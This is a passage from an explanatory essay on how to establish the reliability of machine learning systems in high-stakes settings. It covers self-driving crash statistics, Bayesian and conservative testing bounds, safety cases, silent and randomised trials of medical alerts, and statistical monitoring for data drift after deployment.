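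The results also apply only to Waymo. Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise, a competitor that shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, because Cruise didn't publish the necessary mileage. They add that reading each report, as they did, won't be practical as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

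### Which outcomes do the data settle?

There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets. The two research teams used different benchmarks, and both found large reductions. Waymo's cars had about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58, which is far too large a difference to be luck.

Small samples can be unreliable. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's figures, which cover many more miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin and 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

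Deaths remain unsettled. No Waymo car was in a fatal crash during the 50 million miles of the IIHS study. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so a clean record is hardly surprising. By the rule of three, the true rate could have been up to 6 per 100 million miles, compared with 2.2 for human drivers. (This human rate counts each vehicle in a fatal crash, so it is higher than Kalra and Paddock's rate of deaths.)

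Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock asked for, but their figure assumes that no deaths occur. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, so its total of about three crashes doesn't show how many were fatal. If none or only one was, the death rate would be convincingly below the human one. If all three were, a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a 15% or so chance of three or fewer fatal crashes. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* likewise says that Waymo hasn't driven enough to analyse fatal crashes separately. A lower death rate is likely given the large fall in serious injuries, but the published figures don't prove it, and they don't cover freeways.

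### What the arithmetic assumes

These calculations assume independent trials. Suppose a test set of 10,000 scans comes from 500 patients, and the model either succeeds on all of a patient's scans or fails on all of them. The test then contains only 500 independent trials, so if the model has no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.6% rather than 0.03%.

They also assume that the environment stays the same. Suppose a model fails only on a rare type of fracture that makes up one in 20,000 cases where the developer tests it. The model will more likely than not get through a test of 10,000 cases without a failure. At a hospital where one case in 1,000 has that fracture, it will fail about 1,000 times in a million cases, more than three times the limit of 300 that the test seemed to support. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody knows how to test a program in one environment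 and calculate its reliability in another.

Finally, the system has to stay the same. Strictly speaking, every update sets $n$ back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make a program. They see only one way to become confident in a repair from operation alone, which is to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure. Retraining a model is riskier in this respect than an ordinary repair because it can change the model's behaviour on any input, as the retrained copies of ResNet-50 showed.

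Waymo's software and vehicles changed over the several years it took to drive 271 million miles, and Waymo (2026) announced another version of one of its vehicles on 6 October. Nobody can say exactly how much the old miles count as evidence about the new version. This hardly matters for common outcomes, because new evidence arrives quickly. Comparing Waymo's figures for March and June 2026 suggests roughly 27 injury crashes in the latest 50.7 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 160. But it matters a great deal for deaths, since human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over that distance. A company that changes its system every few months may never collect enough miles on any one version to measure its rate of fatal crashes.

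### Combining prior evidence with operation

Developers usually have some evidence about a system's failure rate before it goes into operation. This evidence may come from simulations, an analysis of the design or years of experience with an earlier version. Bayesian methods express it as a prior belief about the failure rate, then update that belief with the results of operation.

Littlewood and Strigini show how little the second step can add. For a system that has run $t_0$ hours without failing, they give the probability that it will run another $t$ hours as

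$$P(\text{no failure for } t \text{ hours}) = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a}$$

where $a$ and $b$ describe the prior belief. An observer who starts with no opinion has $a=1$ and $b=0$. After 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer should give even odds that the system will last another 1,000 hours. With $a=1$ and a larger $b$, the prior counts as $b$ hours of failure-free running that the observer has already seen. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the system has an even chance of lasting a million more, the observer must begin with a prior worth 999,000 hours. Nearly all the confidence then comes from the prior.

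The exact shape of a prior is also hard to justify. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids some of this difficulty. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$", and the calculation uses whichever prior fits that statement but is least favourable to the system. Suppose the claim is that the rate is at most $r$, a less demanding figure than $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, a good system fails at exactly the rate $\varepsilon$ and a bad one at a rate just above $r$, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. If $\theta$ is the assessor's initial confidence, then after $n$ miles without a failure

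$$P(\text{rate} \le r) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-rn}}$$

In one example, $r$ is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of it. An assessor who is initially 90% sure that the car achieves the lower rate needs about 76 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that it is no worse than human drivers. One who starts 50% sure needs about 300 million, slightly more than Kalra and Paddock's figure. One who starts 95% sure needs no driving, so the conclusion can be no better justified than the initial confidence.

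Those reasons can include the developer's track record, but only if it is long. For an observer who knows only that all $n$ of a developer's earlier products met their target, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will do so at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes out of ten justify about 92%, provided that the new product resembles the old ones, and they say that no convincing measure of such resemblance exists for software. One place to set out these reasons is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

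Aviation's target is impractical to test even with a good prior. If testers start with the same 90% confidence that the true failure rate is ten times better than required, one copy of a system would still have to run for about 95,000 years without a failure.

### Which uses need such low rates?

How low a model's failure rate must be depends on what the model replaces and whether anyone can catch its errors. Aircraft already suffer very few catastrophic failures, a fleet flies millions of hours, and a crew may have no time to correct a flight computer's error. A model that takes over such a function therefore needs an extremely low failure rate.

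Much of medicine is different because current practice fails often. In the MASAI trial, reading by two radiologists missed about 26% of breast cancers, so a trial of about 106,000 women was large enough to compare the methods. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly in 1993 that because human surgeons make mistakes, a moderately reliable surgical robot would often reduce the risk. The same reasoning applies to sepsis alerts and eye screening, as long as staff keep looking for the patients the model misses. Self-driving cars need a death rate that is low in absolute terms, but they too are judged against human drivers.

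A model can beat current practice on average and still introduce a new danger. For example, a program that sets drug doses might choose better doses than doctors do but occasionally order ten times the right dose. If doctors and pharmacists almost never make that mistake, comparing average results isn't enough, and a test of ordinary size can't show that the error is rare enough.

The hospital can instead add a simple program that blocks any dose above a fixed limit. Rushby describes the same arrangement in aircraft, where a simple monitor checks a complex system. The two failure rates can't be multiplied together, because both programs may fail in the same situation. But Rushby reports a proof that the complex system's failure rate can be multiplied by the probability that the monitor contains any fault. If the dosing model orders an overdose once in 10,000 cases, which testing can establish,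 and an assessor is 99.9% sure that the monitor is free of faults, the chance of an overdose reaching a patient is at most about one in 10 million. An assessor could plausibly be that sure about a few lines of code that compare a dose with a limit, but not about a second trained model. Many dangerous errors, such as a missed tumour, also can't be caught by checking a limit.

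## What evidence is needed before a high-stakes use begins?

When neither testing nor a simple monitor can give enough assurance, an alternative is to find out how the model works. Engineers trust a bridge partly because they can calculate the load it will bear, and a hospital might want similar assurance before its staff rely on a model to read scans.

### Does anyone need to know why a model works?

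*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes two views on when doctors may act on the output of a model too complex for anyone to follow. Under the Explanation View, they need an explanation of why the model produced that output. Under the Validation View, it is enough that the model has passed tests as strict as those for drugs and medical devices.

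In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended validation by pointing out how little doctors understand about many treatments, an argument that Ratti and Zuchowski describe in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*. Doctors may know that patients recover more often with a drug without having a theory that predicts this or knowing how the drug acts on the body. Randomised trials still establish that the drug works. Machine learning models also find associations without a theory, and nobody can follow the steps they take, so careful trials might establish that they work too.

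Medical history gives the argument some support. Doctors used aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and the muscle beneath it, did have a clear theory behind it. Surgeons thought removing more tissue would stop the cancer from returning, but clinical trials later showed they were wrong.

In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Juan Durán calls a more general version of this position computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing a model's output if the process behind it usually gives good results, whether or not they can see inside the model. Signs of a good process include technical checks such as validation, a fit with established scientific knowledge, and acceptance by experts after open debate.

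Durán argues that accuracy alone is not enough, and discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 730 of which showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán argues that this result would not justify calling a stranger a criminal, because the network uses nothing that researchers know about crime. The example is weaker as an objection to testing in general, because the labels recorded whom the authorities had pursued, so the test never measured whether the network could recognise an offender they had missed.

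Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, doubt that Durán's signs are such strong evidence. Expert approval is reassuring only where experts already know how to judge such models, and in medicine and criminal justice they still disagree about how far to rely on the models. Durán also doesn't say how to weigh the signs against each other, so a hospital with a good validation study but sceptical doctors can't tell from them whether to use the model.

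Grote and colleagues sort the threats to reliability by when they arise. The threat during development is that no accepted theory explains why large neural networks do well on new cases. Classical statistical learning theory can guarantee that a model's accuracy on its training data is close to its true accuracy, but only if the developer chose the model from a sufficiently limited set of candidates. Large networks can fit almost anything, including random noise, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. In use, the data may change, people may manipulate the inputs, or the model may turn out to rely on a shortcut. Once staff start working with the model, they also have to combine its output with everything else they know about the patient.

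An explanation of a model's predictions would help with some of these threats if it were correct. One neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. This was true in its data, because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have deprived patients with asthma of the care that kept them alive. The pattern improved the model's score on the held-out test, but a doctor who could read the model would have spotted it. A trial of the model's effect on admissions might also have revealed the problem, but only after patients had been harmed.

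Existing explanations are often much less clear than that. One common type, the heat map, colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the output. Holm notes that it doesn't show what about a coloured area mattered, so doctors tend to assume that the model used the features they see there. According to Grote and colleagues, leading explanation methods can contradict one another, and attackers can make them produce misleading results. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can make doctors more accurate when they work with a model. That may be true, but it also needs to be tested.

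Holm's own case for explanation concerns patients' choices. Suppose a model recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. If her doctor can add only that the model is usually right, they can hardly discuss whether the operation suits her. This is a serious objection to letting a model choose treatments. But the patient mostly needs to know how similar women fared under each option, and researchers can learn that from studies of patients without explaining how the model works.

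Explanations are therefore most useful for finding faults that testers can then measure. Even if a model that people can follow misses more cases than a complex one, it may be the better choice if doctors use it better. A hospital can find out whether they do only by testing the doctors and the model together.

### How far does the comparison with drugs go?

Ratti and Zuchowski accept the comparison but warn against copying drug trials wholesale. Researchers learned from experience that randomised trials work for drugs, so they can't conclude that the same trials will work for something else just because it is also poorly understood. The comparison can only suggest methods to adapt, as when the physicist George Gamow got biologists to treat the relation between DNA and proteins as a code to break.

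The most useful idea to adapt from drug trials is that they test a drug under particular conditions. A drug helps at the right dose, in the right patients and alongside the right other treatments, and much of drug development is finding the limits of those conditions. Ratti and Zuchowski propose that developers do the same for a model and state who may use it, on what hardware and software, with what input data and for what purpose. Evidence that a model can inform a doctor's decision doesn't show that it can make the decision itself. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) similarly describes drug development as a way of managing uncertainty.

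The comparison with drugs fails when the product changes. Aspirin is the same molecule it was a century ago, and a new manufacturer can show by chemical analysis that its tablets match the old ones. No such analysis exists for a retrained model, because two versions with the same test score can behave differently on a new camera. A model's behaviour can also change without an update to the model if a scanner's software starts processing images differently.

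Changes to a model also affect its users. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers a doctor and a model that recommend different treatments. The doctor could defer to whichever is more reliable, but the paper concludes that computational reliabilism can't yet settle such conflicts. An update makes this harder because it can change which of the two is more reliable for a given kind of patient. A doctor who has learned when to overrule the old version may overrule the new one at the wrong times.

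### Hazards and the operational domain

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, describes how safety engineers usually work. They first list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, choose safeguards, and write down what the system has to achieve. They build the system only after these steps, and then test it against the requirements.

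Machine learning developers usually start with existing data and see how accurate a model they can build. The National Academies consider this approach so different from safety engineering that combining the two safely requires a new engineering discipline. One obstacle is that nobody can write a complete rule for what a tumour looks like, so the training examples must serve as the specification, and they never cover every case.

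The report also calls for test sets that divide a task into scenarios and state how much harm an error would do in each. A developer would have to keep the risk tolerable for every plausible mix of scenarios:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_{s}\pi_s\,e_s(f)\,c_s \;\le\; \text{tolerable risk}$$

The sum is the same weighted harm as before, with scenarios $s$ in place of patient groups, and $\Pi$ is the set of plausible mixes. For example, 10% of collapsed lungs might have no drain at one hospital and 40% at another. A developer who tests only the average mix could approve a model that is too dangerous for the second hospital.

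A hazard list for a sepsis alert might include a patient whom the alert misses and staff assume is safe, and a score based on yesterday's blood pressure. The list doesn't show how often either happens, so later tests have to measure that.

The developer also has to state the operational domain, meaning the conditions under which the system is meant to work, and a person or an automated check has to detect cases that fall outside it. A hospital can check some limits with simple rules, such as "adults only" or "no score without a recent blood count". Other limits are harder to check. The National Academies give the example of a car that may drive itself only on freeways in daylight and good weather. If the car relies on a trained model to detect fog, that model will make mistakes too.

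Such mistakes set a minimum for the total error rate. Suppose 2% of scans fall outside the domain, the model is wrong on half of them, and a detector catches 90% of them. Then the detector misses 0.2% of all scans, and the model gets half of those wrong. That is one wrong answer per 1,000 scans, however good the model is inside its domain. The detector is also likely to fail on the strangest cases, because a network learns only the features it needs to tell its training cases apart, and these may not include the feature that distinguishes a new disease.

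### Later patients and other hospitals

A developer can test the finished model on patients treated after the training data ended (later-period validation), which can reveal that it depends on practices the hospital has since dropped. Testing it on patients from another institution (external validation) can reveal that it depends on the first hospital's scanners or billing codes. Durán mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to local doctors' judgement. This should have stopped anyone from assuming that its American results applied there, though it doesn't prove that the system was wrong.

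For a hospital that is considering a model, each outside hospital counts as roughly one observation, however many patients it contributes. Suppose a model has AUROCs of 0.70, 0.74, 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83 at five hospitals. The mean $\bar{x}$ is 0.77 and the standard deviation $s$ is 0.051. If the five are a random sample of hospitals, and each figure is precise, a 95% interval for the next hospital is

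$$\bar{x} \pm t_{k-1}\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}} \;=\; 0.77 \pm 2.78\times 0.051\times\sqrt{1.2} \;\approx\; 0.61 \text{ to } 0.93$$

where $k$ is the number of hospitals and $t_{k-1}$ is the usual multiplier for small samples. The interval for the mean is much narrower, at 0.71 to 0.83, and a developer who quotes only that one gives the buyer a misleading impression. The model could be excellent or nearly useless at the next hospital.

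A hospital buying a model therefore needs to test it on its own patients. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, it needs about 140 patients with the disease. If 2% of its patients have the disease, it needs data from about 7,000 patients to include that many cases.

### Stress tests and formal proof

A hazard may rarely arise with ordinary patients, so testers have to create it. In a stress test, they remove a blood result, delay a blood pressure reading, blur a scan or swap the markers on two X-rays, then see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. They can also collect rare cases on purpose. The National Academies mention a classifier that used the snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. A few pictures of dogs in snow would reveal this fault.

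Stress tests can rule out specific faults, but they find only the faults that testers think to check for, and they don't give the error rate in practice. If a model's miss rate rises by 30 percentage points when one blood result is absent, the harm depends on how often that result is absent. If it is absent in 5% of cases, the fault adds 1.5 percentage points to the overall miss rate, and if it is absent in 40%, the fault adds 12.

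A mathematical proof could cover inputs that nobody thought of. In formal verification, a program tries to prove that a network has some property for every input in a defined set. A typical property is that no tiny change to an image $x$ alters the network's answer:

$$f(x') = f(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change that the proof allows. The proof covers every image altered within that limit, not just the million that a test might try.

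According to a National Academies report, such proofs work only for small networks. In the 2023 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, the leading tools worked on datasets of small images such as MNIST, a scale the report describes as orders of magnitude below that of the networks developers use for vision. The most precise methods split the problem into ever more branches, so the computation required can grow exponentially. The tools have probably improved since 2023.

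Even with faster tools, developers would still have difficulty specifying what to prove. Fog changes an image by more than a small amount per pixel, and nobody can write a formula for whether an image contains a car. Some researchers are trying to learn realistic changes such as weather from data and then prove that a network withstands them, but such a proof applies to real fog only to the extent that the learned version is accurate. A small model with a dozen numerical inputs is a better candidate for proof. Its developer might prove, for example, that a worse blood result never lowers the predicted risk. This would rule out one kind of absurd output, but the model's predictions could still be wrong.

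Developers of large models therefore have to fall back on testing, and the National Academies complain that most of it still measures only accuracy.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases, but the people treating the patients don't see its output. This can reveal faults that tests on archived records miss. For example, a hospital may take a blood sample at 8:00 and get the result at 10:00. If the archive files the result under 8:00, a test on archived records gives the model the result two hours early. In a silent trial, the model has to run without the result until it arrives.

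A silent trial also shows how many alerts the staff would get, how often inputs are missing, and whether an alert would come before doctors had acted. Because nobody responds to the alerts, they can't change the outcomes the hospital uses to judge them. With 10,000 admissions a year, 2% of them involving sepsis, the hospital would need about eight months to collect 140 cases.

It learns nothing about how people will respond. Nurses may ignore the alerts, or relax when there isn't one.

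### Testing the model with its users

Most comparisons of models with doctors are a poor guide to how the two would work together. In a typical comparison, a few doctors (the median is four) judge images without the patient's history or records, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021). The doctors compete with the model, although in practice they would consult it.

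People can also use an accurate model badly. Genin and Grote describe a study by Tschandl and colleagues in which dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer with a model's help. Less experienced doctors tended to accept its advice even when they had been confident of a different diagnosis, and they benefited considerably overall. Experienced doctors gained little. They rarely gave up a diagnosis they had been confident about, and when they did, the model's advice was usually wrong.

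A trial's result may therefore depend on which doctors take part. Suppose a trial has three senior and three junior doctors and randomly assigns three of the six to use the model. There is a one in ten chance that all the senior doctors end up in the same group. Adding patients doesn't solve this, because patients who share a doctor tend to have similar outcomes. If $n$ patients are spread over doctors who each treat $m$ of them, and $\rho$ is the correlation between patients of the same doctor, the trial has about as much information as one with

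$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent patients. With six doctors, 600 patients and a correlation of 0.05, that is only about 100. A trial can reduce the problem by letting every doctor use the model for some patients, chosen at random, though doctors may then carry over what they learn from it to the rest.

Doctors who know they are competing with a machine may also try harder than usual. In a colonoscopy trial, Wang and colleagues gave the control group a sham system so that doctors wouldn't know whether they had the real one. A sham can keep the comparison fair, but doctors who know someone is watching may still behave differently than they would on an ordinary day.

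Several philosophers now argue for evaluating a model together with its users. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that nobody can judge a computer system's reliability without considering who uses it and what is ethically at stake. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes counting the joint performance of people and model as one of several signs of reliability. For a hospital, joint performance is surely more than one sign among several, because it is what patients experience. The Swedish mammography trial was so informative because it compared two ways of running a screening programme.

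### A safety case for one alert

None of these studies is sufficient alone, and even many favourable reports together can leave a hazard unexamined. In a safety case, the developer and the hospital state their claims, the evidence, and why the evidence supports the claims. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim.

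In this shortened example with invented results, a hospital wants to use version 3 of a sepsis alert on its adult wards. The hospital's main claim is that patients there will be at no greater risk than before and that more patients with sepsis will get antibiotics in time. It set the criteria before seeing any results.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The alert finds patients whom staff have not yet recognised | Only an alert that precedes treatment can speed it up | Silent trial with 7,000 admissions: 140 had sepsis, the alert found 98, and 56 of those alerts came before staff had acted (criterion: at least 50) |
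| Staff can answer every alert | An alert that nobody answers helps nobody | Same trial: 840 patients flagged in eight months, or three to four a day (criterion: at most six) |
| Old or missing data never produce a reassuring score | A simple rule hides the score if any key input is more than six hours old | Stress test: testers removed or delayed inputs in 3,000 archived cases, and the rule hid every score |
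| Patients without an alert are treated no later than before | Staff keep their usual checks, so a missed case is no worse off | Randomised trial: the 95% interval excludes an average delay of more than 10 minutes (criterion: 15) |

Setting out the argument makes it easier to criticize. A reviewer can point out that nurses would answer 15 alerts for every patient found early, and ask what they would otherwise be doing. The stress test supports an error rate of at most about 0.1%, but only for the kinds of missing data that the testers tried. The average delay could be under 10 minutes even if a few patients waited for hours, so the hospital should also check the longest waits.

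The table also shows which tests to repeat after a change. If the developer retrains the model, the results of the silent and randomised trials may no longer apply, but the rule about old data still works. If the hospital changes its record system, the rule needs to be tested again.

A safety case can still be wrong. People who want to install a product may collect evidence in its favour and overlook a hazard, and a neat table can make a weak study look stronger than it is. The hospital should therefore ask someone who gains nothing from approval to try to refute the case.

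### What does waiting cost?

Gathering this evidence takes time, and patients may die while a useful model goes unused. London points out in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that statistical methods often outperform clinicians at diagnosis and prediction, and that clinicians routinely overestimate their own ability at both. Requiring strong evidence about the model but none about the doctors it would assist favours current practice, even where current practice is worse.

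A rough calculation shows when the delay is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the probability that an alert works, $b$ the lives it would then save each year, and $T$ the years that testing takes. If it doesn't work, let $h$ be the deaths it would cause each year, and $L$ the years before anyone noticed. If testing reliably separates the two cases, it saves lives on average when

$$(1-p)\,h\,L \;>\; p\,b\,T$$

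Suppose a working alert saves two lives a year, a bad one causes one death a year for five years, and testing takes 0.7 years. Testing is worthwhile unless the hospital is already more than 78% sure that the alert works. If a working alert would save ten lives a year, because current care is very poor, that threshold falls to 42%. The objection therefore holds for some uses. A clinic with no eye specialist may reasonably accept a screening model on less evidence than a clinic with a good specialist, provided it has somewhere to send the patients.

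But the hospital has to know that the alternative is worse, and the usual comparisons with doctors are too artificial to show it. Genin and Grote describe a model for childhood cataracts that did better than doctors in a study of past cases but was less accurate than senior consultants in a later randomised trial. Confidence that a treatment must help can also be badly mistaken. Researchers expected beta-carotene and vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but more of the people given them got cancer, and more died, than in the comparison group.

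Hospitals can limit what patients lose while evidence is being gathered. They can run stress tests and external validation at the same time, and several hospitals can share one randomised trial, though each still needs a local check. After the silent trial, a hospital can introduce the alert on a few wards at a time, in random order, and compare them with the wards still waiting. Some patients then benefit during the trial, and randomising the order adds little delay, because few hospitals could train the staff of every ward at once anyway.

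## What should be monitored after deployment, and how is a decline detected?

Once every ward has the alert, no wards are left waiting to serve as a comparison, and the hospital needs another way to notice if the model gets worse. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring a model continually while it is in use, under a plan that states how to respond to the results. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a plan for such monitoring in only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools. The review looked at gaps in what companies report, so some tools may have unpublished plans. The paper describes current practice as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

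### What to watch

The measurements available soonest are the least informative about errors. A hospital can see within minutes that a blood result is missing, but it may need weeks to establish whether a patient had sepsis. The delay between making a prediction and learning the true outcome is called label lag.

| What to measure | What it can reveal | When it is available | What it leaves open |
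|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as age and blood results | New kinds of patients, a new scanner or laboratory test | At once | Whether the model makes more errors |
| Telemetry: operating signals such as missing inputs or late results | A broken data feed, a change in record-keeping | At once | Whether the model makes more errors |
| Users' overrides | Alerts that staff consider wrong or useless | Within hours or days | Whether the staff or the model were right |
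| Calibration | Predicted risks that are too high or too low | After the label lag | Whether decisions got worse |
| Error rates by subgroup | A group of patients whom the model fails | After the label lag, once there are enough cases | The cause |
| Patients' outcomes, such as time to antibiotics or deaths | Whether using the model still does any good | After weeks or months | Whether the model or something else caused the change |

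Telemetry is easy to collect and deserves more attention than it usually gets, since missing inputs had the most consistent association with declining calibration in Kopanitsa's four systems. Overrides are quick to count but hard to interpret. If doctors begin to dismiss more alerts, the model may have got worse, or the ward may be short of staff. A falling override rate isn't necessarily a good sign, because doctors may have stopped checking.

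Outcomes matter most to patients, but treatment prompted by an alert can change them, which makes some error counts misleading. If the hospital reviews only patients with an alert, it learns how many alerts were false but not how many sepsis cases the model missed. To measure sensitivity, it also has to look for sepsis in patients without an alert.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 publications, 36 of them from outside the academic literature. Methods for tracking data and performance were much more mature than methods for checking responsible use, including fairness.

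### Has the data changed, or has the model got worse?

Dolin and colleagues propose that hospitals treat these as separate questions, each with its own statistical test. Let $p_{t_0}$ be the distribution of the data before deployment and $p_{t_1}$ the distribution some time afterwards. The data test compares two hypotheses:

$$H_0: p_{t_0} = p_{t_1} \qquad H_1: p_{t_0} \ne p_{t_1}$$

The performance test uses a measure $M$, such as sensitivity, and a margin $\tau$, the largest fall that the hospital is willing to tolerate:

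$$H_0: M_{t_0} - M_{t_1} \le \tau \qquad H_1: M_{t_0} - M_{t_1} > \tau$$

In both tests, the hospital keeps $H_0$ unless the evidence against it is strong. It decides in advance what rate of false alarms to accept, commonly 5%. The margin is a medical judgement about how large a fall would matter to patients. A variant of the performance test compares current performance with a required minimum instead of with the starting point.

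Data can change a great deal without making the model unacceptably worse. Suppose a sepsis alert detects 84% of cases in patients under 65 and 74% in older patients. At first, 40% of cases are in older patients, so overall sensitivity is 80%. Then a large care home opens nearby and that share rises to 60%. A test for changes in the data would easily detect the shift in patients' ages. But overall sensitivity has fallen only to 78%, so if the hospital tolerates a fall of five points, a performance test should not report an unacceptable decline.

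In concept drift, a model can also make more errors while its inputs look the same as before. A test of the inputs alone can't detect this, so finding no change in them doesn't show that the model is still working.

The two tests can also disagree on real data. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system and a model that looked for 14 findings on them. The data test compared summaries of the images, combined with the model's outputs, from different periods. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the model's average AUROC stayed about the same. An algorithm extracted the correct answers used to calculate the AUROC from radiologists' reports, so the AUROC is only as reliable as that algorithm.

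The data test was also more sensitive to some changes than to others. It detected a change when the researchers replaced 5% of a sample with patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% when the new patients were 65 and over. With 4,000 images in each sample, the test detected extra male patients once they made up 40% of the sample and the usual mix of patients made up the rest. It never detected them with 500 images, and a small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

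Even so, the data test is useful when outcomes arrive late, because the hospital can use a positive result to decide when to pay for a proper review. A positive result can also show that the review's sample is out of date. Suppose 10% of a model's alerts are wrong for men and 20% for women, and staff check 90 alerts for men and 10 for women each month because that used to be the mix of alerts. They find an error rate of 11%. If the mix reverses and they keep the old sample, they will still find 11%, although the true rate is now 19%.

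### Monitoring in seven hospitals

A change in the data can also coincide with a serious loss of performance. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the monitoring of a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The test for changes in the data did not require knowing which patients had died. It compared a neural network's outputs for earlier and later patients, because the full records have too many variables to compare directly.

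| Change | Did the data test detect it? | Change in AUROC in some groups |
|---|---|---|
| Model from community hospitals used at academic ones | Yes | −0.05 for patients aged 65 and over |
| More sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) at two hospitals | No | |
| Fewer BNP tests (for heart failure) at one hospital | Yes | −0.26 for diseases of the nervous system, −0.23 for mental and neurodevelopmental disorders |
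| Fewer D-dimer tests (for blood clots) at one hospital | Yes | −0.16 for digestive diseases, −0.11 for tumours, −0.09 for circulatory diseases |
| COVID-19 | Not over the whole period, but in April 2020 | |

Replacing a laboratory test with a better version caused no detectable shift, but a change in how often doctors ordered a test was associated with large losses in performance for some patients. A hospital that asked its laboratory only about new equipment would have missed the change in ordering.

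The exact losses are less certain. Subasri and colleagues examined many diagnostic groups, and the largest of many differences is usually exaggerated by chance. Their margins of error also seem to reflect variation between models retrained from five random starting points, not the number of patients in each group.

They also let a positive data test trigger retraining, and report that during the pandemic this raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model alone. That is hard to believe, because an AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, which is at best barely better than guessing. On test data from 2019 and 2020, the model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups for which the paper gives figures. The 0.44 may be a misprint. The researchers also appear to have chosen the retraining settings on the same period they used to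 judge the result, which would inflate the benefit. Their study is good evidence that a data test can find changes worth investigating, but it doesn't establish how much automatic retraining helps.

### How many cases does it take to notice?

Suppose the hospital requires its sepsis alert to find 80% of cases, and sensitivity has fallen to 70%. It wants an 80% chance of noticing, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if sensitivity is still 80%. The number of true cases it needs is approximately

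$$n = \left(\frac{z_{0.95}\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2} + z_{0.80}\sqrt{0.7\times 0.3}}{0.8-0.7}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1.645\times 0.400 + 0.842\times 0.458}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 109$$

The $z$ values come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two chosen probabilities. The hospital would flag a decline if the alert found 80 or fewer of the 109 cases.

Only patients who actually had sepsis count toward the sample. If 6.5% of patients have it, about the same share as in the Michigan study, staff have to determine whether each of about 1,680 patients had sepsis. At 20 true cases a month, this takes more than five months, plus the label lag. The alert would miss about 11 additional patients with sepsis in that time.

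Tolerating a small fall makes the test much slower. If the hospital accepts anything down to 75%, it has to distinguish 70% from 75% instead of from 80%, which takes about 480 cases, or two years of data. A hospital should therefore consider the waiting time when deciding how large a fall to tolerate.

Dolin and colleagues suggest ways to monitor with fewer confirmed diagnoses. One is to have experts review the cases likely to be most informative, such as those where several models disagree. Another is to use a substitute that arrives earlier, such as a laboratory result or a billing code. They warn that substitutes can be noisy and get worse over time. Epic's use of billing codes to define sepsis shows how misleading substitutes can be.

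### A running count

A hospital that waits for 109 cases before checking the results will be slow to notice a collapse. If it checks every month using the same 5% rule, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a method from industrial quality control, updates after every case and accounts for the repeated checks.

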